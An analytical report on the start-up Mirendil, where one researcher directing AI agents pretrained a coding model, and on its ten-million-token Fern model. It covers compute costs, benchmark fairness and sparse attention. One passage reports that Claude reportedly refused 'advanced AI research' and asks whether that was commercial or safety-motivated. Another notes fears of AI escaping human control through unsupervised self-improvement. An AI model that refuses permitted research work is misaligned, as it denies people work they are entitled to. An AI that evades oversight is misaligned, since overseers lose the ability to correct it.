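Bornstein and Aubakirova write that most of the major AI laboratories have built some version of the platform for their own staff. The laboratories designed these platforms for internal use and have little reason to give them to competitors. According to Summify, the founders say in the podcast that a company that trains a model and charges people to use it loses business when customers learn to train their own.

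Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using its tools to develop products or services that compete with its own, 智东西 reports. Anthropic responded that the restriction is standard practice among major model providers and helps stop foreign rivals from eroding America's lead in AI.

Dina describes such terms as stopping outsiders from using AI to build better AI. The ban that 智东西 describes is narrower, because it depends on what the customer is making. It would clearly cover a company that used Claude to develop a rival chatbot. A university's drug-target model hardly competes with Claude, so the ban probably wouldn't apply to the biology laboratory. What counts as competing could become less clear as Anthropic moves further into drug research, although Deutscher reports that Anthropic says it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies".

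A block inside the model would be a more serious obstacle for scientists. Bornstein and Aubakirova write that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research, as well as dangerous requests involving biological weapons and cyberattacks. They had just invested in a company that benefits from such a block, and they do not say what counted as "advanced". The block would have stopped the drug-target laboratory if it covered writing training code in general, but not if it covered only work on frontier models.

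Their post is also from June 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with newer versions, so it is not good evidence of what Claude refuses to do now. Any block could also be motivated by safety rather than commercial interest. Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement as a potential risk, and some safety researchers fear AI could escape human control if it rewrote its own code unsupervised. According to 智东西, Neyshabur and Mehta think people can supervise the process safely.

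Instead of using Mirendil, scientists can start from an open model and use general coding agents, which can already write and run training code, as autoresearch showed. Bornstein and Aubakirova say that Chinese developers currently supply most of the open models needed for this, but do not expect that to last. Mirendil also has a direct competitor in Thesis, a start-up that has advertised on the website of the investor Y Combinator. Thesis wants to let researchers anywhere "invent the next AlphaFold", and promises to make AI discovery ten times faster and ten times cheaper.

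## One researcher and AI agents train Mirendil-Base, July to October 2026

Mirendil published its first result on 21 October 2026, in a report titled *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*. Working with AI agents, one researcher had pretrained Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters, in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. If the project ended shortly before the announcement, it started in early July, a week or two after the company's launch.

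Training Mirendil-Base with a single researcher was unusual. A model of this size normally takes at least several dozen people, and big companies often use several hundred, according to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). Some study how to design the model and how it will behave at larger sizes, while others clean and mix trillions of tokens of data or keep thousands of chips running. Mirendil wanted to know whether one person could cover all these jobs by directing agents, since its plan to let scientists build their own models depends on this.

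### The rules of the experiment

Mirendil set rules that made the project harder than an ordinary training run:

- The researcher and the agents started with an empty code repository. They could not use an existing pretraining framework or inherit code from earlier projects.
- They could use general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX.
- All the training data had to be public, such as open-source code on GitHub, web pages and public datasets. Mirendil bought none.
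- They could not use synthetic data, which is text that an AI model writes for use in training.
- They could not use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

PyTorch and JAX handle the basic mathematics of neural networks, such as computing gradients. Developers still have to work out how to split a model across a thousand or more chips, feed in data fast enough, and restart after a crash. Most teams start from a framework that already handles these tasks.

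Mirendil-Base came second to the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the company's own test of code prediction. Distillation cannot explain that score, because the project banned it. A developer with mediocre methods can otherwise get a capable model by training on the outputs of a stronger one.

The researcher and the agents started with an empty repository, but they had existing work to draw on. 字母榜 reports that they looked at some popular open-source projects as examples, and the models behind the agents had very likely been trained on plenty of public training code and papers about pretraining. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can rebuild and tune known engineering, but much weaker evidence that they can invent new methods.

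The data rule also has a gap, because a developer who generates no synthetic data can still collect some by accident. By 2026 the public web contained a great deal of AI-written text and code. Microsoft AI (2026) used no synthetic data to pretrain its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and also tried to remove AI-generated content from the sources it collected. It was also stricter than Mirendil in that it used no open-source training datasets and processed every source itself. Mirendil allowed public datasets, whose creators had already done some of the collecting and cleaning.

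### What the agents did and what the researcher decided

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the researcher decided what to try and whether to believe the results. The agents ran the experiments, diagnosed failures and wrote more than 99% of the code. Press accounts describe this division of labour for the project as a whole, but it varies by stage because some stages are much easier to hand over than others.

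The first job is the data pipeline, the software that collects and cleans the training data. Code needs particular care because programmers copy it so often that the same file can turn up in thousands of GitHub projects. 智东西 reports that the agents built the infrastructure, then collected the data and kept refining it. Judging whether the cleaning worked is harder to delegate. If an agent writes a filter that deletes 40% of the files, somebody has to decide whether those files were junk. Under Mirendil's arrangement, the researcher made that decision.

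Mirendil credits part of the project's efficiency to an improved architecture (the design of the model's layers). The usual choice at this size is a **mixture of experts**, where a layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token to only a few of them. All five models that Mirendil compared with its own are mixtures of experts. The parameters that such a model uses on any one token are its **active parameters**. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, takes roughly as much arithmetic to train as an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters.

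Testing every idea on a full-size model would take too much computation, so developers run small experiments first. Magic, another start-up that wants to automate AI research, found that many changes that improve tiny models do not improve big ones (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). So its team trains three models for every change, the largest with a hundred times as much computation as the smallest, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help at full size. Suppose one change lowers the loss by 3%, 2% and 1%, from the smallest model to the largest, and another lowers it by 1%, 2% and 3%. The second is the better bet, although the first looks three times as good on the smallest model. An agent can easily train all six models, but it could also easily stop after the two smallest and pick the wrong change, so it matters who decides which results to trust.

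Small runs also help determine the data mixture, the share of the training text that comes from each source. Replacing some web pages with code might make a model better at completing a function but worse at understanding the English comment that describes it. Mirendil lists careful tuning of the mixture among its efficiency gains. Agents can try dozens of mixtures, but the best one depends on what the model is for. Magic tests its models on 167 subjects, including some it has deliberately neglected, such as local news and sport. Mirendil-Base is for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, so Mirendil can presumably neglect many subjects too.

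Low-level optimisation means rewriting **kernels**, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A kernel might save time by doing two operations in one go, instead of writing an intermediate result to memory and reading it back. Mirendil says this work made its training more efficient too. This stage is probably the easiest to give to agents, because a computer can time the new kernel and check its output against the old one's. 字母榜 points out that Google already uses its coding agent AlphaEvolve to optimise its AI training.

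Mistakes become expensive in the final run. Magic's first attempts at larger runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and its team spent a long time hunting for bugs. A typical emergency is a sudden jump in the loss, which could come from a damaged batch of data, a faulty chip, or a number too large for the format the chip uses. An agent can read the logs, go back to the last saved copy of the model and continue without the suspect batch. If the loss stays down, the batch was probably the cause. If it jumps again, somebody has to choose between further repairs and stopping the run. 字母榜 describes the researcher as the person who hit the brakes at critical moments.

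The 99% figure measures who wrote the code, which is a poor guide to who made the important decisions. Changing the data mixture takes one line of code, and stopping a bad run may take none. 杨 also applies the figure to running experiments and fixing faults, but 字母榜 and MoveTheNeedle.news apply it only to the code. It would be hard to measure 99% of troubleshooting.

智东西 lists choosing algorithms among the agents' jobs, which is research rather than routine engineering, while MoveTheNeedle.news says the researcher picked the ideas. Both could be right if the agents suggested and compared options and the researcher made the final decision. The agents' share of the research would then depend heavily on how often the researcher accepted their suggestions. A list of those suggestions, with the researcher's decision on each, would show how close the agents came to doing the research themselves.

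It would also help to know how much the other employees contributed. Mirendil had about 20 technical staff at its launch, and someone had to arrange for the chips and build the software that the agents ran in. Colleagues who helped with this would not count as part of a pretraining team, but a lone researcher elsewhere would have to do that work or pay someone else to do it.

### What $10 million buys

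Mirendil's figure covers the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run. A rough calculation can show whether the amount is believable. It needs four assumptions:

1. Mirendil spent the full $10 million on rented Nvidia B200 chips. In fact some of it paid for the agents, and Mirendil also has access to Google's own chips.
2. Each chip cost $2.90 an hour. That is what Vergnes paid in September 2026 for the small model described earlier.
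3. Each chip did as much useful work per hour as Vergnes's chips, about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
4. Half the total went into the final run, and the rest into experiments and everything else.

The sums are then:

chip-hours = $10,000,000 / $2.90 ≈ 3.4 million

operations = 3.4 million × 4.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵

final run = half of that ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴

That many chip-hours would keep about 1,350 chips busy day and night for three and a half months.

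The third assumption is the weakest. Vergnes trained a small model on a single machine. A large run spreads the model over many machines, which spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Magic reports a cost of about $4 million for a run of 1.63 × 10²⁴ operations on the same generation of Nvidia chips. At that rate, $10 million buys 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, of which 2.0 × 10²⁴ go to the final run. This is just over a quarter of the first estimate, and probably closer to what Mirendil got.

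The other side of the comparison is what a model needs, which is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The press accounts of Mirendil-Base give neither number. Magic has worked out the total for several open models, however, and the two rates turn those totals into approximate costs:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost at Vergnes's rate | Cost at Magic's rate |
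|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | $6.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $2.0 million | $7.2 million |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | $4.4 million | $16 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $6.4 million | $24 million |

These are the costs of repeating each final run at 2026 prices, and say nothing about what the developers actually paid.

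With $5 million for the final run, Mirendil could have afforded the first three at Vergnes's rate and none of them at Magic's. But a run not much smaller would have fit the budget even at Magic's rate. A model with 20 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $4.4 million. So the budget is believable without any dramatic breakthrough in efficiency.

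A model with 500 billion parameters that used all of them on every token would need 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the same 15 trillion tokens, which would cost about $30 million even at Vergnes's rate. If Mirendil-Base is near the top of its size range, it almost certainly uses a mixture of experts, or else it trained on far less text than its competitors.

If the final run cost $5 million and took 30 days, each day cost about $167,000. The researcher's judgement was therefore valuable, because letting a broken run continue over a two-day weekend would have wasted about $333,000.

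### What the figure leaves out

The computing bill excludes salaries, but one researcher's pay would add little to it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic advertised pay of up to $850,000 a year for its Discovery team, which comes to about $250,000 for three and a half months. A team of 40 at that rate would cost around $10 million, as much as all the computing. Using one researcher also saves the time it takes to find and hire 39 more.

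The cost leaves out know-how, which is much harder to price. In their years at Google and Anthropic, Neyshabur and Mehta had learned which ideas other teams had tried and what a healthy training run looks like. 字母榜 argues that the project has hardly lowered the barrier to entry, because few engineers could direct agents through a job like this and most small teams cannot find $10 million.

The first half of that argument is a serious problem for Mirendil, whose intended customers don't know how to do this. An experiment led by an experienced AI researcher can't show whether a chemist would have noticed that an agent's result was too good to be true. The second half is less damaging than it sounds, since a customer like the drug-target laboratory only needs to adapt a modest existing model.

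The $10 million also leaves out most of the cost of developing the models behind the agents. Mirendil-Base was the company's first base model, so the agents must have run on other developers' models, perhaps with some further training. Mirendil paid for the tokens the agents used. The developers had already paid to create the models, almost certainly far more than $10 million for the best ones. Excluding that earlier spending is normal, but Mirendil's approach depends on other companies continuing to supply strong models, at least until its own can take over.

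### Other small teams

Vergnes had already pretrained a language model alone, writing the code for the $998 model in the evenings and debugging it on a single consumer graphics card. Mirendil's budget was about ten thousand times larger. Training at that scale involves many machines and routinely runs into problems that never appear on eight chips.

Magic is a closer comparison. On 8 September 2026, six weeks before Mirendil's announcement, Magic described itself as "likely the smallest team in the world" training models with trillions of parameters. It reported that its latest model, trained for about $4 million, predicted text better than every open base model Magic had tested. That figure isn't directly comparable with Mirendil's much higher one, because it covers a single run, while Mirendil's includes the experiments that led up to it.

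Magic also took much longer to get there than Mirendil, which started with an empty repository and had a finished model in three and a half months. Magic has made three more generations of its training method since late 2024, and the newest is 505 times as efficient as the one it used then. The largest runs of the four generations add up to 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $20 million at the price of the latest run, not counting smaller experiments.

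It is hard to say how much of that speed came from the agents. The founders' experience must have helped, and so must the work that other developers had published by the summer of 2026. Magic's team may well have used agents too. One way to separate these effects would be to give a second, equally experienced researcher the same budget and an ordinary pretraining framework, but no agents, and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but a cheaper version could use a small model and several researchers, some with agents and some without.

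### Base-Large and Base-XL

Mirendil was already training two bigger models when it announced Mirendil-Base:

| | Parameters | Progress reported on 23 October | Progress reported on 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil-Base-Large | 500 billion to 2 trillion | 80% | about 80% |
| Mirendil-Base-XL | 2 to 10 trillion | 19% | about 20% |

The November figures, from 智东西, are probably the October figures, rounded. If they were new, Base-XL would have advanced about one percentage point in three and a half weeks, and at that rate would need more than five years to finish.

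杨 (2026) writes in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* that Base-Large is for long, difficult tasks and Base-XL is for the most complex work. Neither model had a release date at the end of October.

According to 字母榜, Base-XL had almost caught up with Base-Large's score by the time it was 19% trained. This is less surprising because a larger model usually learns more from each token, but it also takes more computation to process each one. If Base-XL has ten times as many active parameters as Base-Large, it has used ten times as much computation after the same number of tokens. It would be fairer to compare the models after the same amount of computation, but the two percentages aren't enough to do that. 杨 reports that both models were improving about as much as Mirendil expected from their size.

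The budget of under $10 million applies only to Mirendil-Base. The final run, put at $5 million in the earlier calculation, would cost $50 million with ten times the active parameters and the same amount of text. Agents can reduce the number of people a project needs, but they don't change how the cost of compute grows with model size.

### Why Mirendil does not call this recursive self-improvement

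After its agents built the AI model, Mirendil wrote that it did not think it had reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, although it was closer than before, according to 字母榜.

The process was not autonomous, because a researcher decided what to try and when to step in. Mirendil concluded that agents had shifted the bottleneck from the size of the expert team to computing power, data and the judgement of whoever directs the agents. An autonomous system would have to supply that judgement itself.

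The loop was also incomplete because the agents that built Mirendil-Base ran on other developers' models. Mirendil-Base could not have replaced those models immediately, since Mirendil first had to post-train it into Fern.

Mirendil expects its models to help build their successors, and thinks each model that is better at AI development will make the next one cheaper and faster to build. It could test this by giving two groups of agents the same training project, budget and researcher, with one group running on Fern and the other on the models that built Mirendil-Base. If the Fern group produced a better model, Mirendil would have completed one cycle of this process. It would then have to repeat the test with Fern's successor to find out whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

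## How well Mirendil-Base predicts code, and what the test shows

A base model often fails to follow instructions, so asking it to fix a bug is a poor test of how well pretraining went. Developers instead calculate its loss on text it was not trained on, as in pretraining but without adjusting the parameters.

**Cross-entropy** is the average loss over the whole test:

cross-entropy = average of −log(probability given to the correct token)

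Training software usually takes the natural logarithm here, which gives the loss in units called nats. With base 2, as in the earlier examples, the loss is in bits. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

Loss per token is fine for comparing two versions of one model, but it can mislead when the models use different tokens. Suppose one model cuts the billing line, `total = price * quantity`, into five tokens with an average loss of 0.8 nats, and another cuts it into eight with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 4 nats, so they gave the complete line the same probability, about 1.8%. The second model's average is lower only because its loss is spread over more tokens.

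The solution is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the model. The line takes up 24 bytes however a model cuts it, since each character of ordinary code is one byte. **Bits per byte** is therefore:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token × tokens ÷ bytes) ÷ ln 2

That is (0.8 × 5 ÷ 24) ÷ 0.693 = 0.24 for the first model and (0.5 × 8 ÷ 24) ÷ 0.693 = 0.24 for the second.

### The scores

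Mirendil tested its model on its own code and on seven outside repositories, which it had not used in training, according to 杨. 字母榜 names five rivals and reports these results for the outside code, where lower is better:

| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | post-trained | 0.193 |
| Mirendil-Base | base | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.3 | probably post-trained | third |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | base | fourth |
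| Nemotron-550B-Base | base | fifth |

The fifth rival, Inkling, is listed among the models but not ranked. 杨 names the three trailing models in a different order but gives no scores, so that list may not be a ranking. The missing scores matter more than these differences. If GLM-5.3 scored 0.223, second place means very little, but if it scored 0.30, Mirendil-Base was well ahead of it.

字母榜 calls the measure cross-entropy but doesn't give the unit. It is most likely bits per byte, because a score per token could not rank these models fairly. The size of the numbers also fits that unit. In the 2022 paper on gated state spaces, a model with under 400 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.12 on code. That is 1.08 bits per token, or about 0.47 bits per byte if a token averages 2.3 bytes. A model at least 250 times as large, trained four years later, could plausibly score about half as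 many bits per byte.

The same assumption of 2.3 bytes per token turns the two scores into probabilities:

probability = 2^(−bits per byte × bytes per token)

Mirendil-Base: 2^(−0.222 × 2.3) = 2^(−0.511) ≈ 70%

Kimi K3: 2^(−0.193 × 2.3) = 2^(−0.444) ≈ 74%

Mirendil-Base gave the correct token a probability of about 70% on average, and Kimi K3 gave it about 74%. These figures depend heavily on token length. At four bytes per token, they would be 54% and 59%.

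They are also geometric means, which a few bad predictions can lower sharply. A model would average 70% if it assigned 99% to nine tokens out of ten and only 3% to the tenth. Code is somewhat like this, because closing brackets and repeated variable names are easy to predict, while the start of a new function is much harder. If Kimi K3 did equally well on the nine easy tokens, it would need to assign about 5% to the tenth to average 74%. The gap between the two models could therefore come entirely from a small number of hard tokens.

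### Whether the comparison is fair

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its developer Moonshot AI's Kimi website. That is 5.6 to 28 times the size of Mirendil-Base, so trailing Kimi K3 by this margin is not a poor result for Mirendil-Base.

Beating DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is more impressive. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). By the earlier estimates, its final training run probably took 1.3 to 5 times as much computation as Mirendil's.

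However, Mirendil-Base is a coding model and DeepSeek V4 Pro is a general one. Much of a general model's training is on material such as history, medicine and ordinary conversation, which does little to improve its score on a code repository. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing a model for code, but it is weak evidence that one researcher and some agents matched the skill of DeepSeek's pretraining team. To show that, Mirendil would need to beat a code-only model that an ordinary team had trained on a similar budget.

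The comparison also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, because computing the loss requires the model's probability for every token of the test code, which companies with closed models rarely provide. Placing second in this comparison therefore doesn't mean placing second in the industry. Even Kimi K3 scored lower than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published in July, according to Willison.

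#### Post-training

字母榜 points out that base models usually predict text better than post-trained ones. A base model learns to match how often people write each thing, while post-training teaches a model to produce a good answer, which may be one of many.

Suppose programmers name a certain variable `total` half the time and `amount` the other half. A base model gives each name a 50% probability, so its loss is always 1 bit. After post-training, the model might give `total` 95%. Its loss is then 0.07 bits when the programmer wrote `total` and 4.3 bits when the programmer wrote `amount`, for an average of 2.2 bits. The post-trained model has a much worse score, although its own programs would work just as well.

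Kimi K3 came first despite this handicap, so 字母榜 concludes that its real lead over Mirendil-Base is larger than the scores show, which seems right. Mirendil-Base's win over GLM-5.3 is also weaker evidence of its ability if Mirendil tested a post-trained version of GLM-5.3. Its wins over DeepSeek and Nemotron are unaffected because those were base models too. Mirendil could measure the effect by running Fern, its own post-trained model, through the same test.

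#### Agent-written code

The AI researcher Chenglei Si made a different criticism. A test on agent-written code rewards whichever model saw more recent agent-written code in training.

Agents tend to have recognisable habits, such as explaining obvious lines in comments and checking for errors that can't happen. A model trained on a lot of agent-written code will easily predict the next such comment without being any better at programming. This objection applies most strongly to Mirendil's own repository, which agents wrote almost entirely. Mirendil also collected other agents' code by accident, despite the ban on synthetic data.

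The seven outside repositories partly address this, since Mirendil's agents did not write them. But 字母榜 describes them as new, and by 2026 a new project was quite likely to contain agent-written code as well. Mirendil-Base may also have had more recent training data than its main rival, Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, when Mirendil's project was at most a few weeks old, so Mirendil could have kept collecting public code for months after Moonshot had finished.

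Mirendil could fairly reply that its models will be used to read and extend code that agents wrote, so predicting such code is a useful skill. I think that is a good defence of the test as a measure of usefulness to Mirendil, but not of the ranking, because a rival could close the gap just by training on newer data.

#### Copied code

Excluding seven repositories from the training data does not exclude all the code in them, because programmers often copy code. A new repository can contain a ten-year-old file that appears hundreds of times in the training data.

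Even a small amount of copied code in the test can noticeably change a model's average score. Suppose a model scores 0.25 on new code, but 10% of the test consists of copied files on which it scores 0.01. Its average becomes 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.226, which is almost 10% lower. For comparison, the gap between Mirendil-Base and Kimi K3 is 13%.

Every model in the test gets some of this help, so it distorts the ranking only if some get more than others. It could even have worked against Mirendil, which could remove the seven repositories from its own training data but not from its rivals'.

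The obvious fix is to search the training data for passages that also appear in the test and leave them out of the score. Mirendil can do this for its own model but not for the others. Testing on code from before agents were common would deal with Si's objection but make copying much worse, because every developer has had years to collect that code. Private code that people wrote by hand and never published would avoid both problems. A large company with an old in-house system could supply some.

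#### Seven repositories

Seven repositories is also a small sample, so one unusual repository could change the ranking. A model that scored 0.185 on six repositories and 0.444 on the seventh would average 0.222, the same as Mirendil-Base. It would rank behind a rival that scored 0.193 on all seven, despite beating that rival on six of them. One easy repository could also put a model ahead of its rivals. The score for each repository would show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

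The result could also depend on how much of the repository each model could see while predicting, which the press accounts leave out.

### Predicting code and fixing it

Mirendil calls Mirendil-Base "a competitive coding model". The test supports this for predicting code, which is related to programming but not the same skill. MoveTheNeedle.news writes that a different evaluation would be needed to find out whether the model could deliver working software fixes.

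Predicting code requires some understanding of it. To guess that `quantity` comes after `price *`, a model has to keep track of which variables exist and what they are for. A whole repository requires thousands of guesses like this, so a model that couldn't follow a program would score badly.

The score weights every bit of loss equally, although some symbols in a program matter more than others. If the billing program should give a discount on orders of 100 items or more, but the programmer writes `>` instead of `>=`, customers who order exactly 100 items pay too much. On a correct 10,000-byte version of this file, a model that gives the right symbol a probability of 10% loses log₂(90/10), or about 3.2 bits, more than a model that gives it 90%. Spread over the whole file, that is 0.0003 bits per byte, about a ninetieth of the gap between Mirendil-Base and Kimi K3, so it barely changes the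 score even though the symbol determines whether the bill is right.

A base model learns what programmers write, including their mistakes, so better prediction can even mean favoring incorrect code. If a bug is common enough, the best predictor will give it a high probability.

One response is to score only the text that matters for the task. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from scratch on records of coding agents at work, and measured bits per byte only on the commands and edits the agents wrote. The test covered 495 sessions from 66 repositories, all kept out of training. Chai used this score to guide every round of the research before trying any model on actual bugs.

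The models then attempted 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The largest model, with 905 million parameters, solved 34, and the smallest, with 22.8 million parameters (not counting those that represent its vocabulary), solved 3. So a prediction score can be a useful guide to building models that fix software, at least when it is measured on the right text.

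That is encouraging for Mirendil's general approach, but it doesn't apply directly to the 0.222 figure. Chai's models were trained only on text of agents using tools, which included bug fixes from beginning to end. Mirendil measured prediction across repositories, where a lot of the text is comments, settings and routine code that nobody needs an AI to fix. Its model also had to go through post-training before it could work as an agent. A good base model makes post-training more likely to succeed, but the only way to find out is to do it and test the resulting model on real tasks, as Mirendil did with Fern.

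### Independent evaluations

No independent evaluation of Mirendil-Base seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The reported scores come from the company's own test.

To repeat that test, an outsider would need either Mirendil-Base's parameters or a service that returns the model's probabilities for code the outsider supplies. Access to Fern would not be enough, even after its release, because post-training has probably changed the probabilities.

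Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. If Mirendil named the exact version of each repository and said how much code each model could process at once, other researchers could recompute their scores and look for copied files in the test, even without access to Mirendil's model.

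## Fern and its ten-million-token context window, October 2026

Mirendil announced Fern 0.1 on 26 October 2026, five days after Mirendil-Base. Fern is Mirendil-Base after a short round of post-training. It can follow instructions, run commands, read the output and keep changing a program until its tests pass.

Fern's most unusual feature is a context window of up to 10 million tokens. 杨 reports that this is about 23 MB of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. It could hold all of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, or dozens of complete records of agents at work, possibly more than a hundred.

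Context windows measured in tokens are hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently. Fern's figures work out at about 20 tokens per line of code. Willison (2024) quotes an estimate from the start-up Magic that its 100-million-token model could hold about 10 million lines, or about 10 tokens per line. If both companies were describing similar code, ten million of Magic's tokens hold about twice as much code as ten million of Fern's.

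### What the window is for

Mirendil designed Fern for people who develop AI models. They could use it to work on a large code repository, find out why a training run failed, review what their agents did, or audit training data for duplicates and junk.

Suppose the loss in a training run jumps on the fourth day because one machine restarted with an old copy of a data file on the first day. The log records the restart in a line that looks harmless, so an agent with a small window would search the logs for words like "error" and miss it. A model with all four days of logs and the code in its window could notice that the file's version number doesn't match the one in the code.

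Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), which announced a rival product, makes the general argument that software that searches or summarises the material first may discard a detail the model later needs. The argument is good for problems like the restarted machine, where nobody knows what to search for. It is weaker when the search term is known. For example, a programmer or an agent can find every use of the variable `quantity` with an ordinary text search in a second or so.

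The window is also small next to a pretraining dataset. Fifteen trillion tokens would fill it 1.5 million times, and Fern could not spot two copies of a document if they landed in different windows. Ordinary software already finds exact copies across a whole dataset with little compute. Fern would be more useful for reading a sample of the data and identifying the kinds of junk the cleaning rules miss.

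### The cost of attention

Very long windows are expensive because of attention. An attention layer works like this:

1. It turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values using those weights, and passes on the result.

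The third step uses this formula:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The ten-millionth token needs about ten million scores. All the tokens in the window together need about 50 trillion, compared with half a trillion for a window of one million tokens. The model has many layers, each with many "heads", and every head computes its own full set of scores.

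Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because its design is public and its size is within the range Mirendil gives for Mirendil-Base. It has 126 layers with 128 heads each, and each head's queries and keys are 128 numbers long. If it could read ten million tokens, attention alone would take:

operations ≈ 2 × layers × heads × head size × tokens²

2 × 126 × 128 × 128 × (10⁷)² ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁰

That is more than a quarter of the computation that Vergnes used to train a small model for $998. At the same price per operation, reading one full window would cost about $270, before the model began its answer.

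#### Memory

The model also has to store the keys and values of everything it has read, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Developers call this store the key-value cache:

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model keeps both a key and a value. Llama's 128 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and each number takes up two bytes:

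2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 10,000,000 ≈ 5.2 trillion bytes, or 5.2 TB

The model's parameters take up only about 0.8 TB. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a single user's cache would fill 65 chips. Magic did the same calculation in 2024 for a window ten times as long and got 638 chips, within about 1% of this formula's result.

Dense attention, the ordinary kind, reads the whole cache every time the model writes a token, so a 1,000-token answer would mean reading 5.2 TB a thousand times.

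#### Accuracy

In a long window, irrelevant tokens can take most of the attention, and spending more money does not fix this. Suppose one earlier token is relevant and has an attention score of 10, while all the others score 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 96% of the attention weight. With ten million, it gets 0.2%, and its score would have to rise to about 19 to get back to 96%.

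Long distances between tokens also cause problems, because most models use these distances to determine token order. A model trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens has never processed a distance of five million, and it may behave unpredictably when it does. Training on longer sequences would help, but few documents are millions of tokens long. Mirendil may have less trouble finding them than most companies, since whole repositories and agents' records can be very long.

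### Ways to make long windows cheaper

Most newer methods use **sparse attention**, where each token attends to only a small subset of the earlier tokens. The hard part is choosing which ones.

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches, including MoBA and DeepSeek's DSA. MoBA divides the text into blocks, scores each block using the average of its keys, and reads only the highest-scoring blocks. DSA uses a lightweight scorer to rate every earlier token, then applies full attention to the highest-scoring ones. Both methods save a lot of computation, but their first pass still covers the whole text for every new token, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation in that pass.

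Wang and colleagues avoid this by building a tree of summaries. Each summary covers 16 tokens, each summary on the next level covers 16 of those, and so on. At ten million tokens the search would go as follows:

1. Score about 2,400 top-level summaries, each covering 4,096 tokens, and pick the best 256.
2. Score the 4,096 smaller summaries inside those, and pick the best 256.
3. Do the same again one level down.
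4. Read the 4,096 individual tokens inside the final 256.

Each new token then requires fewer than 15,000 comparisons instead of ten million. The method also renumbers the positions of the compared tokens, so no distance is ever larger than the model saw in training. The researchers applied the method to a model with 4 billion parameters, training it on texts only 32,000 tokens long. At one million tokens, the model scored 60.5 on the long-context test RULER. The best competing method scored 40.0, and ordinary attention with a common extension technique scored 1.6.

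Any such method can miss relevant text. If the summary of a 4,096-token section doesn't reflect the one odd line in the log, the search never opens that section. The tree also doesn't shrink the cache, because the model has to keep every token in case it needs it later. For inputs of one million tokens or more, Wang and colleagues moved the individual tokens from the AI chip to the host computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower.

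Subquadratic says the computation required by its own sparse attention grows in proportion to the length of the input. Its published times are consistent with this. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin answering with one million tokens of input and 45.00 seconds with four million, which is 4.4 times as long. With dense attention, it would have taken closer to 16 times as long.

Other methods can save computation without much loss of accuracy, at least on shorter texts. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that dropping less relevant tokens barely changed a Llama model's scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. But the documents in LongBench average only about 8,000 tokens, and a method that works at that length could still fail at ten million.

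Developers can separately reduce memory use by storing each number in the cache in one byte instead of two, which would halve the cache's size. They can also replace some attention layers with state-space layers like those in Mehta and Neyshabur's 2022 paper. These layers keep a running summary that stays the same size however long the input is.

Mirendil has said little about which of these methods it uses, although it mentioned new kinds of attention in an early job advert. Press accounts of Fern don't describe its attention, its memory use or the price of filling its context window. A window that costs hundreds of dollars to fill would suit an occasional hard investigation, but not hundreds of agents that each need a full window all day.

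### What Fern can do with ten million tokens

Mirendil reported in its announcement of Fern that the model's next-token loss keeps falling as the input grows to ten million tokens. This is an achievement because models often get worse beyond a certain input length, as one model in the 2022 paper did.

Falling loss is weak evidence of understanding, though. Code and logs are repetitive, so a model can lower its loss by copying a long file name that last appeared eight million tokens ago. The average loss would also barely change depending on whether Fern used the line about the restarted machine.

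#### The RULER test

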